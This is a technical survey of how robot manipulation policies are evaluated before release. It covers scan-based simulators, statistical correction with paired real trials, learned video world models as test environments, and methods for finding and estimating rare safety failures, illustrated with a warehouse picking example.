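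Weight and friction also affected success rates, by up to 15%, but had little effect on how well the simulator ranked the policies. The ranking is therefore good enough for choosing between candidates. A gate with a fixed threshold needs accurate success rates, so an error that depends on a guessed friction coefficient is a serious problem, as is the 14-point error that remained on the drawer task after every visual correction.

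### Simulators built from scans

A simulator built to resemble the robot's workplace generally predicts real performance better than a generic one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports that real performance had a correlation of 0.895 with performance in simulations that copied the real tasks, but −0.475 with performance on a general simulated benchmark.

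SIMPLER's photographic backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, and RobotArena ∞, a later system, has the same limitation. Many current policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, whose view of the background changes with every movement. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions.

The user films the room and the robot separately, for a few minutes each. Using a technique called *Gaussian splatting*, software represents each as small coloured discs and adjusts them until images rendered from the discs match the video. It also extracts solid surfaces so that a physics simulator can calculate contact. The arm's discs move with its joints. A generative model turns photographs of each loose object into a 3D model. A new scene takes less than an hour to build, including less than 20 minutes of human work.

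Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and tested four policies. They ran each policy 20 times in each real scene, for a total of 480 real rollouts. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, even though some performed well on real robots and others poorly.

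Four policies are very few for calculating a correlation. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, *r* would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it would be at least 0.81 about one time in ten. High values in all six scenes are much stronger evidence than a high value in one, but all six scenes use the same four policies.

Simulated scores have also correlated well with results from larger sets of real trials. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a shared programme of real-world robot evaluations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), another simulated benchmark, reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 RoboArena trials. Its correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

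Before testing each policy in PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues briefly retrained it on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies accurately. In a separate experiment, they combined real movement with simulated images and found that appearance was the main source of error.

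The simulation gate therefore tests a modified copy of the policy the team wants to release. Retraining can change how a network behaves in unexpected situations, so the copy's result is weaker evidence about the original. The team could release the retrained copy instead, but would then have to use it in the real trials too.

Appearance may also have been the main problem because the test objects were rigid. Jain and colleagues used the physics simulator's default contact settings and acknowledge that soft objects and complicated contacts are still hard to simulate. In a warehouse full of plastic bags, errors in the physics could matter more than those in the images.

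### Three simulators tested on the same policies

Most of these studies test one simulator, often the researchers' own. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), published in June, compares three simulators using the same five policies and nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts. It covers changes in lighting and image quality, in the layout of the objects, in the wording of the instruction, and in the objects themselves. These are the average results:

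| Simulator | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light retraining of the policies | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER did much worse here than in its developers' study, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The policies and some of the tasks were different, and none of the five policies here was a barely trained one that would rank last in any simulator. SIMPLER's averages also leave out unfamiliar objects, which it didn't test.

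The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies correctly when the instructions were reworded, but its rank correlation was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. A team that has validated its simulator for one kind of change therefore can't assume it works for another.

*A Practical Recipe* also reports that unfamiliar objects reduced success most on the real robot, followed by new layouts. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced success by far the most. A team that used VLA-Arena to plan its real trials would have focused on layouts and paid too little attention to unfamiliar objects.

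The last row of the table supports the PolaRiS finding that some retraining on simulated data makes the simulated test more accurate. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulated results were a poorer guide to which changes do the most damage than with no retraining, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulated scenes.

The real results are also quite uncertain, because each policy had only five real rollouts per task for each kind of change, or 45 across the nine tasks. With 45 rollouts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. REALM's MMRV of 0.030 means that the real success gap in each policy's worst ordering mistake averaged 3 points across policies. This is smaller than the standard error, so some of REALM's apparent mistakes may be errors in the real ranking.

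### Correcting simulation with paired real trials

A team that needs an accurate success rate can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim, which is based on prediction-powered inference. The team tests the policy on the real robot in *n* situations and repeats each of them in simulation. It also simulates *N* further situations without a real counterpart. If *Y* is the result of a real trial and *f* the result of a simulated one, the estimate of the real success rate is

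(average of *f* over the *N* further trials) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* pairs).

Suppose the warehouse team runs 20 paired trials. The candidate succeeds in 60% of the real ones and 75% of the simulated ones, so the simulator overestimates its success rate by 15 percentage points. In 1,000 further simulated trials, the candidate succeeds 72% of the time. The corrected estimate of its real success rate is 72% − 15% = 57%.

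The estimate is lower than the 60% from the real trials because the 20 paired situations seem to have been slightly easier than average. In simulation, the candidate scored 75% on them and 72% on the larger sample, so the method subtracts 3 points from the real result.

The benefit of the method depends on how much it reduces uncertainty. The further simulations and the pairs are separate samples, so their variances add:

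Var(estimate) = σ²_f / *N* + σ²_(Y−f) / *n*.

Here σ²_f is the variance of the simulated results and σ²_(Y−f) is the variance of the difference between the real and simulated results in a pair. Using the real trials alone would give a variance of σ²_Y / *n*. The team can make the first term as small as it likes by running more simulations, but reducing the second takes more real trials or a better simulator. With unlimited simulation, the method therefore saves real trials only if σ²_(Y−f) is smaller than σ²_Y.

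In the example, everything depends on how many of the 20 pairs disagree. There must be at least three disagreements, since the candidate succeeded 12 times in reality and 15 times in simulation. There could be more if some picks failed only in simulation and others failed only in reality. The estimate is 57% in every row of this table:

| Pairs that disagree | Standard error | Real trials needed for the same precision without simulation |
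|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 points | 36 |
| 5 | 10.8 points | 21 |
| 7 | 12.9 points | 14 |
| 9 | 14.7 points | 11 |

The 20 real trials alone have a standard error of 11.0 points. If the simulated and real results disagree in three trials, adding the simulation improves precision about as much as 16 more real trials would. With five disagreements it adds almost nothing, and with seven the team would do better to ignore the simulator. We would expect nine disagreements if the simulated and real results were unrelated.

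Equivalently, the method can save real trials only if the correlation ρ between *Y* and *f* is greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y), because σ²_(Y−f) = σ²_Y + σ²_f − 2ρσ_Yσ_f. When real and simulated results have the same variance, ρ must exceed 0.5.

Here, ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results across individual situations for a single policy, whereas the earlier studies correlated average scores across several policies. A simulator can rank five policies perfectly and still be poor at predicting which picks a given policy will fail. A high correlation in a ranking study therefore doesn't guarantee that SureSim will reduce the amount of real-robot testing needed.

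Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with two policies and about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Their analyses used 60 paired evaluations each. For the first policy, ρ was about 0.7 and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%, so the 60 pairs were as informative as about 80 real trials alone. For the second, ρ was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. To get even these correlations, they averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions, because a single rollout's outcome is partly random.

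These savings are smaller than the variances alone suggest. For the first policy, σ²_(Y−f) was 0.054 and σ²_Y was 0.104, which would allow a saving of up to 48% with unlimited simulation. Part of the difference arises because Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which is a stronger guarantee than the large-sample approximation behind the variance calculation provides.

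The guarantee also assumes that both the paired situations and the further ones come from the same mix as the real work. Badithela and colleagues didn't have 3D models of thousands of real objects, so they took most of their simulated objects from an existing library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. The second policy scored 82.0% on simulated copies of the real objects and 77.2% on the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate from its real score of 82.5% to about 78%. The new estimate is better only if the library objects are closer than the 120 real objects to what the robot will handle.

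In a third test, Badithela and colleagues left out the second policy's hardest starting position. The policy's average real score rose to 98.3%, the correlation fell to −0.05, and the method saved nothing. The variance of the real results was 0.014, less than the 0.029 variance of the differences.

A skill that is nearly ready for release often fails so rarely that its real results hardly vary. The simulator can then reduce the uncertainty only by predicting the few individual failures. A skill that fails on 1% of picks has about a 55% chance of completing 60 real trials without a failure. If it does, pairing those trials with simulated ones would show how often the simulator produces failures that don't happen in reality, but not whether it can predict real failures.

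## Learned world models as test environments

A learned world model can replace a physics simulator when a warehouse is full of objects that are hard to simulate, such as plastic bags. In some developers' own tests, world models rank policies about as well as good physics simulators do. But a comparison of seven world models on the same tasks found much weaker agreement with real-world results, and many of the errors can make a team miss the failures it is looking for.

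### One test, step by step

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built for a robot with two arms and four cameras. A test runs like this:

1. Each camera takes one picture of a real scene, and software tiles the four pictures into a single image. The test uses no other real observation.
2. The policy receives the image and an instruction, and plans the next second of movement at 50 actions per second.
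3. The world model receives the image and the planned positions of the arms, and generates the video that the cameras would record.
4. The policy receives the newest frames and plans again. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until eight seconds have passed.
5. A person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

The world model is Veo 2, Google's text-to-video generator, further trained on robot recordings. It starts from random noise and removes it in steps until it has a video that fits the starting image and the arm positions.

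*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) replaced the human judge with GPT-4o, a model that accepts images as well as text. In this system, now called WorldGym, GPT-4o receives a sample of the frames and the task description and answers whether the robot succeeded.

Many policies also need the positions of the robot's joints, which video doesn't supply. The easy substitute is to give the policy the positions the arm would have if it had carried out the last command exactly. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a world model to predict joint positions along with the video, so a policy can react when the arm stops short.

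### Where errors enter and how they build up

In a world model's predictions, the robot arm may not follow its commands. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) guides its world model by drawing the planned arm positions into each camera's view. If the recorded camera position is slightly wrong, the drawing doesn't line up with the arm in the training video, and the model learns an imprecise link between command and movement. Correcting the camera positions cut the average error in the gripper's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels on one dataset.

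Contact is harder for world models to predict than free movement. A model may show a package rising with the gripper even though the fingers closed beside it. In one of the Veo videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one.

Either kind of error then carries over into later steps of the loop, because no real image arrives to correct it. If the predicted image wrongly shows a package in the gripper, the policy carries the package to the vehicle and sets it down, and the judge counts the run as a success.

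Suppose each block of predicted video has a 98% chance of keeping the rollout on course, and that errors are independent and never cancel. The rollout then predicts the right outcome 85% of the time after 8 blocks, but only 60% of the time after 25. To be right 95% of the time over 25 blocks, each block would need a 99.8% chance. Real errors can cancel, and many don't affect the outcome, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly small errors add up.

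The judge also adds errors. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had two AI models label the outcomes of rollouts from video, and the two agreed 90.1% of the time. At least one must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate was at least about 5%. An expert settled the disagreements, but a team that relied on one such judge alone couldn't tell a skill that fails on 1% of picks from one that fails on 3%.

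### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of one robot policy on five tasks, such as putting a toy bunch of grapes into a particular compartment of a box. They made 80 test cases by combining different starting scenes with different wordings of the instruction, including typing errors and Spanish, and ran the same cases in the world model and on real robots. Including the altered scenes described below, the study took more than 1,600 real trials.

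The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. But the predictions were too low, possibly because faults in the video, especially around small objects, spoil some attempts that would have worked. A gate that required 90% success in the world model would therefore reject some versions that reach 90% on the real robot.

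Eight seconds of video can show a candidate picking something up and putting it down, but not building a steep wall of boxes at the back of the belt, which takes many picks. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more from several cameras as a milestone still to be reached.

They also tested scenes that had not been physically set up. An image editor changed the overhead picture according to a written description, for instance by adding a pink brush to a scene with a banana, and a second version of Veo 2 generated the views from the other three cameras. There were four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The researchers then physically recreated the edited scenes as closely as they could to check the predictions.

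For the best policy, the world model predicted that extra toys would affect performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation of 0.06. Four unrelated pairs of scores would reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time, so this result alone is modest evidence. Comparisons of five policy versions under each kind of change support it. Their correlations were also strong, though weaker for unfamiliar objects, which all five versions handled badly.

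The videos also suggested why the policy failed. With an unfamiliar object on the table, it often reached for a familiar one instead, such as the banana when the instruction named the brush. A success rate alone would not reveal this problem, which a team can address by collecting more data with new objects.

The last part of the study searched for dangerous behaviour. A language model filtered the proposed scenes and kept only those with a hazard and an ambiguous request, where neither the picture nor the words alone revealed the safe action. In one scene, a person's hand was close to a red block and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The predicted gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. Choromanski and colleagues rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same.

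The study gives these examples but doesn't report how many predicted dangers failed to appear in reality, or how many real dangers the world model missed.

### Invented successes

The Veo system underestimated success, but other world models tend to overestimate it, which is worse for a safety gate. Robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the training data contains thousands of examples in which the gripper closes and the object rises with it, and very few in which the object stays behind.

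Quevedo and colleagues found that their world model underestimated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overestimated policies whose actions didn't. The warehouse team's recordings come from the working version, so this bias would favor the candidate, whose picks differ from those recordings. If both skills really succeed on 92% of picks, the world model might score the working version at 88% and the candidate at 95%. Quevedo and colleagues report that their model still ranked policies correctly, so the bias was smaller than the differences between the policies they compared. But a candidate that is only slightly worse than the working version could still score higher.

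Li and colleagues measured invented successes directly in the DreamTrue study. They took recorded movements, shifted the gripper's end point, and had the world model predict the result. Three people then checked the videos for implausible interactions, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. After ordinary training on recordings, 77 of 160 videos contained such an interaction. The researchers then trained the world model further on altered movements, so that it learned to produce videos that scored better with a second model, which had learned from human labels to spot these faults. The number of faulty videos fell to 10.

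A general video-quality score did not reflect this improvement. On recorded movements, it was 72.84 before the extra training and 72.51 after. A team choosing a world model by that score would have kept the earlier model, which generated false interactions in almost half of the altered cases.

Li and colleagues also compared predicted success rates with those in a physics simulator, for 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. The average error was 7.1 percentage points, against 12.9 for a baseline model. Most of the baseline's extra error came from predicting success for grasps that had failed. However, the policies supplied their actions in advance and didn't respond to the predicted images, so the test didn't check the model's predictions in a closed loop, where errors build up.

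Another difficulty with training on altered movements is that nobody knows what would really have happened, so the scoring model can only judge whether a video looks possible. If the gripper catches the edge of a plastic bag, the bag may slip or hold, and both look possible. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar method for a world model called HF-WM. They alter the timing of the grip or the position of the gripper in successful recordings, then reward videos that follow the altered movement and look physically sound. This too can remove impossible outcomes without teaching the model which of the possible ones is right.

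ProWorld gets its failures from a physics simulator, which does supply an outcome for each failed action, if only a simulated one. Wang and colleagues added 71 hours of simulated data containing many kinds of failure to a training set of almost 6,500 hours. They then compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks and fitted a straight line to the 12 points, with and without the simulated failures. The lines give these values:

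| Real success | Predicted, without failure data | Predicted, with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

The failure data made the predictions for weak policies more accurate. But a policy that never succeeds would still score 11%, and the prediction for a strong policy became slightly worse. Both lines pull scores towards the middle, so good and bad skills look more alike than they are.

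### Realistic video and faithful video

A world model can produce visually impressive video and still be unreliable for evaluating policies. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which properties make a world model good at this task. They built a benchmark, WMBench, from 2,989 real recordings of eight tasks. About half show a person controlling the robot, and the rest show policies succeeding and failing. They compared seven video world models and four ways of giving the model the robot's actions.

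They also took 324,000 short video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition. Each full rollout chains 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 rollouts. Three people graded each one against the real recording from the same starting point:

| Grade | Outcome matches reality | Video is faithful and stable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
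| 1 | No | Yes |
| 0 | No | No |

The main finding is that a model's usefulness for evaluation depends mostly on whether its video keeps following the robot's actions over a long rollout, and much less on how realistic it looks over a short one. This is partly a result of the grading, since a video can get the top grade only if the robot's movements match the recording. But the middle grades are in the right order for a test environment, because a distorted video with the correct outcome is more useful to the warehouse team than a flawless one in which a package doesn't fall when it should.

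In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues asked whether world models also predict how a policy fails. They ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in the physics simulator RoboTwin, with 50 rollouts of each policy on each task, and repeated the rollouts in seven world models. They also ran the simulator a second time to see how well a perfect world model could do given the randomness in the rollouts.

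| | Best world model | Simulator run a second time |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage of the task | 0.095 | 0.903 |

DW05 is the best world model in the first two rows, and Ctrl-World is the best in the third. The six models other than DW05 had success-rate correlations ranging from −0.307 to 0.260, so most were nearly useless for ranking these policies, and one tended to rank them backwards.

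The two types of failure are planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The team also needs to know the stage at which a policy fails so that it can fix the right part. When one policy sorted blocks by size in the simulator, 66% of its attempts failed at grasping the small block and 16% at placing it. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. Engineers who relied on that model would have worked on placement, although most of the failures in the simulator happened during the grasp.

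In the last test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene that make a policy fail. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes whose simulated success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees lowered a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of only 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better.

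Across all the pairs, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. The pairs were chosen for their large changes, so any model that reacts weakly or randomly to a change in the scene would usually understate them. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that world models have a special bias towards optimism. Whatever the cause, a team that used one of these models to find out how far it could tilt the conveyor belt before the skill failed would probably overestimate the limit.

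All these figures measure how well the world models imitate RoboTwin, a physics simulator, so they can't establish how well the same models would match a real robot.

### How much a correlation of 0.95 means

ProWorld's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, while the rival models Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World reached 0.67 and 0.33 in the same test. ProWorld's result seems hard to reconcile with the weak results in WorldFailBench.

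ProWorld's correlation of 0.95 is based on 12 points. If the points are independent, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. For Ctrl-World, the interval is −0.30 to 0.76, so the difference between the two models is probably real. The simulated failures raised ProWorld's correlation from 0.93 to 0.95, but that change is far too small to be meaningful with so few points.

The 12 points aren't independent, though. They are three policies on four tasks, and if some tasks are much harder than others, a world model can get a high correlation just by predicting which tasks are hard. Here is an invented example in which the model ranks the three policies backwards on every task:

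| Task | Real success of A, B and C | Predicted success of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15%, 20%, 25% | 25%, 20%, 15% |
| 2 | 35%, 40%, 45% | 45%, 40%, 35% |
| 3 | 55%, 60%, 65% | 65%, 60%, 55% |
| 4 | 75%, 80%, 85% | 85%, 80%, 75% |

Over the 12 points, the correlation is 0.94 and the rank correlation is 0.89. A team using this model to choose a policy would pick the worst one every time.

Nothing suggests that ProWorld ranks policies backwards, and Ctrl-World's low score indicates that predicting which tasks are hard is not trivial. But the 0.95 figure doesn't show whether a new skill beats the old one at the same task, which is what the warehouse team would want to know. Zhang and colleagues calculated their correlations within each task and then averaged them, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't raise their figures. This may explain much of the difference between the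 two studies' results.

The team also needs to know whether a world model that works on one set of tasks will work on another, and there is little evidence that it will. Ma and colleagues kept the test recordings separate from the training recordings, but both cover the same eight tasks. The last stages of ProWorld's training adapt it to a particular robot and its cameras. Wang and colleagues also tried two policies on six longer tasks, including tying a knot, and report that predicted success followed real success, but with only two policies, each task gives a single comparison.

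A world model that gives useful estimates in one study may do poorly in another. Choromanski and colleagues cite Ctrl-World among systems that gave useful estimates of policy performance on familiar tasks, but its correlation was only 0.33 in the ProWorld study and 0.17 in WorldFailBench. The change of tasks may be the cause, or researchers may set up someone else's model less carefully than their own. Either problem could also affect a team that adopts a published world model.

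It therefore has to run its own paired trials. As with a physics simulator, it can also use these trials to correct the predicted success rate by prediction-powered inference. WMBench's grades are more informative for this purpose than a correlation between averages, because they show whether each rollout ended the same way as the real one.

### Must the model pass a test first?

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) argues that test results from a world model shouldn't count as safety evidence until the model has passed a series of checks. Traditional safety testing runs an untrusted policy in a trusted simulator, which engineers build from known physics and can check part by part. A world model is learned and has no such parts, so testing a policy in one means using one unverified network to test another.

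They also argue that a world model, like off-policy evaluation, has to extrapolate when a new policy takes actions that are rare in the recordings. The more a candidate's behavior differs from the old version's, the more reason there is to test it, but the less the recordings reveal about it.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, borrowing from established rules for accrediting simulators and for stating the limits within which a car's automated functions are safe. A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next.

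| Level | What the developer must demonstrate | What a verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video is coherent and lifelike | Nothing |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and up to a stated length of rollout, and the system refuses inputs outside them | Valid within those limits |
| L3 | Failures at and beyond the limits are visible, and a method separates the world model's errors from the policy's | Still valid only within the limits |
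| L4 | Success in the model goes with success in reality, according to measurements | Safety evidence, within the limits |

They tried the lower levels on two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). Each model generated video for 400 driving situations in response to commands such as "curve left". A separate network then estimated the car's path from the video.

| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
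| Difference from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Difference from real video, measure more sensitive to motion faults | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Videos in which the car performs the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista makes more realistic video, but Epona follows commands better, so choosing by appearance would select the worse test environment. Both reach L1 because they beat the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight manoeuvres. Even Epona stays within the 1.8 m limit, half the width of an American traffic lane, for only about as long as a car needs to brake hard from motorway speed.

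The results show that more realistic video does not always follow commands more closely, but two models are too few to show how often this happens. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but used published ones for Vista. The network that estimates the path from video has an average error of 0.77 m on real video, which is much smaller than the difference between the two models.

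The ladder also has weaknesses. The Veo study provides the kind of evidence L4 requires, with hundreds of real trials, but its system has no stated limits and doesn't refuse unfamiliar scenes. Under the ladder's rules, the system would stop at L1 and its verdicts would have no evidential value, which seems too harsh for a model that correctly ranked eight policies. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet established whether the levels are in the right order. L4 may also be too lenient, because it requires a correlation, which can be perfect even when every predicted success rate is far too high.

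They also call a world model's sim-to-real gap immeasurable, because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded. Physics simulators also generate unrecorded futures, yet Choromanski and colleagues measured the gap for their scenes with paired trials. The two kinds of simulator differ in how well such a measurement applies to new conditions. If the warehouse changes to a slippery wrapping, engineers can measure its friction, enter the number in the physics simulator and have some reason to trust the result. A world model has no friction setting, so engineers can check its predictions for the new wrapping only against trials with that wrapping or recordings of it.

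### Scenes too dangerous or costly to stage

Despite these doubts, the main argument for using a world model is that some scenes would otherwise go untested. No responsible team would put a person's hand beside a block to find out whether a robot will crush the hand. A physics simulator could avoid the danger, but someone would have to build the hand, the laptop and the scissors as 3D models that move and break correctly. An image editor can add them to a scene from a one-sentence instruction. Ordinary trials also take a lot of work. Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 2,500 real rollouts took 100 hours of human work, and a team may want to repeat that for every new version of a skill.

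A team can use a learned world model to look for dangers without accrediting the model first, because a predicted danger is only a reason to run a real test. For example, if the model predicts that the gripper will touch a person's hand, the team can rebuild the scene with a dummy hand and see whether the real gripper touches it. If the prediction was a false alarm, the team has lost an afternoon.

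A learned world model is much less useful for showing that a skill is safe than for finding dangers. Recordings of robots contain hardly any injured hands or broken screens, so the model has the least training data for dangerous scenes. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found world models inventing successes and understating the effects of small changes, and both errors would make a dangerous skill look safe. Even if no gripper touched a hand in 10,000 edited scenes, that result would limit the failure rate only inside the world model, and the team can't check every scene with a dummy hand.

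## Searching for rare failures and proving their absence

A grasping skill that swings the robot's arm into a person once in a million picks will probably pass every simulated test described so far, because the tests will end before the failure happens. Engineers can either steer the simulation towards such rare failures or try to prove that they are impossible under stated assumptions.

### Why random simulation misses rare failures

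If a failure happens once in a million rollouts on average, 10,000 independent rollouts have about a 1% chance of producing it, and it takes about 693,000 to reach a 50% chance.

Estimating the failure's rate takes far longer. An estimate based on *k* failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√*k*, so a 90% confidence interval of ±30% requires 1.645/√*k* = 0.3, or about 30 failures. The warehouse team would need 30 million simulated picks to see that many. At five seconds a pick, a simulator running seven times faster than real time would take about eight months.

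### Falsification

*Falsification* is a search for one rollout that breaks a stated requirement. The requirement must be precise enough for a program to score. Many researchers write it in *signal temporal logic*, which combines inequalities with terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually, within 50 steps".

Every rollout then gets a *robustness score*, which is positive if the rollout meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. Suppose the gripper must always stay more than 0.5 m from any person. If *d*(*t*) is the distance at time *t*, the score is

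ρ = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 0.5).

A rollout whose closest approach is 0.62 m scores 0.12, and one whose closest approach is 0.45 m scores −0.05. An "eventually" requirement uses the maximum instead of the minimum, because it only has to be met at one moment.

Pass-or-fail results can't guide a search until it finds the first failure. With scores, the search can run a few scenarios, keep those with the lowest scores, and vary them slightly, perhaps with a heavier box or a person standing closer, until a score drops below zero. But it can get stuck in a scenario that every small change makes safer, while a real failure exists in a very different scenario.

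Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, use these scores without the search. They have in mind a regulator who can watch a policy act but can't inspect its code. The regulator writes the rules, scores recorded rollouts, and tells the designer which rules the policy breaks most often or most badly. One of their two tests used a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drives to a target among obstacles. The designers responded to the scores by penalising jerky turns and closeness to obstacles, then trained the policy further. These are the shares of simulated rollouts that met each rule:

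| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 steps of a sharp turn, turn gently for at least 5 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Move away within 50 steps after coming within 0.5 m of an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

The first policy was undertrained, and the second had a few hundred more training episodes as well as new penalties. Without a comparison policy that got only the extra training, we can't tell how much the regulator's feedback contributed.

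The real robot then drove at half speed in an area 2.5 m square. Both policies reached the target, and the retrained one took a smoother path, though with more turns than in simulation. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot, but that figure matches the simulated rise from 9% to 36%. The paper presents only example paths for the real robot.

ROVER's other test, a racing game, shows why average compliance is a poor guide to rare failures. Retraining raised the share of runs that obeyed a stay-on-track rule from 8% to 99%, but the worst violation was just as severe, scoring −19 both before and after. Sakano and colleagues state that they don't address rare events or coverage, so a team would need to add a search for the remaining failures.

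### Looking for likely failures

A falsifier may return a failure that is very unlikely to happen, such as one that needs ten wild sensor readings in a row. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. A learning program chooses a disturbance at each step, such as a sensor error or a sudden move by another car. It receives a reward when the tested system fails and a penalty of −log *P* for each disturbance of probability *P*. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the failure with the smallest total penalty is the most probable one.

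In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learning program found that dense fog disabled a simulated car's perception and made it stop mid-drive. The finding is useful because real cars also drive in fog.

Researchers now run similar searches on learned robot policies. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a search that changes an object's shape. A vision-language model picks points on the surface, and an optimiser pushes or pulls them while keeping the overall change small. The search found shapes that caused severe failures in grasping, precise insertion and handling jointed objects, which standard tests had not revealed. In grasping, points chosen by the model led to failure in fewer steps than points chosen by a person. Other projects, including *RedVLA* (2026) and *FATE-VLA* (2026), look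 for failures of *vision-language-action policies*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The warehouse team could train on the package shapes that make its candidate fail. But it couldn't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody knows how often such packages will come down the belt.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* recovers a failure rate from a deliberately biased test. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in normal use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. The team draws *n* scenarios from *q* and gives each failure a weight:

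estimated failure rate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ **1**[*x*ᵢ fails] · *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ).

The test draws scenarios in proportion to *q*(*x*), which cancels the *q*(*x*) in the weight's denominator, so the expected result is the failure rate in normal use. Off-policy evaluation applies the same kind of weight to recorded actions.

Suppose one package in 10,000 is a torn bag, and the candidate swings dangerously on 1% of torn bags and never otherwise. Its failure rate is then one in a million. The team makes half of the simulated packages torn bags, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 6,000 rollouts it sees about 30 failures and estimates a rate of 30 × 0.0002/6,000, which is one in a million. Without oversampling torn bags, the team would need 30 million rollouts for the same precision.

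The method requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero wherever a failure can happen, and even then it can mislead. If the candidate also fails on one intact package in a million, its true failure rate doubles. The test includes only 3,000 intact packages, so there is a 99.7% chance that none of these failures appear and the estimate is about half the true rate. The estimate is correct on average only because, in the other 0.3% of cases, a single failure has a weight of 2 and makes the estimate about 167 times the true rate.

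*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2023) is a prominent application of the method to driverless cars. In the basic test, a simulated driverless car travels 400 m along a two-lane highway. The surrounding cars behave as in recorded traffic, except that a neural network occasionally makes the most threatening one do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

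The network has to learn when to interfere. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a similar task because almost every moment of driving is harmless. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments, which made up over 99% of all time steps, and trained the network on the rest.

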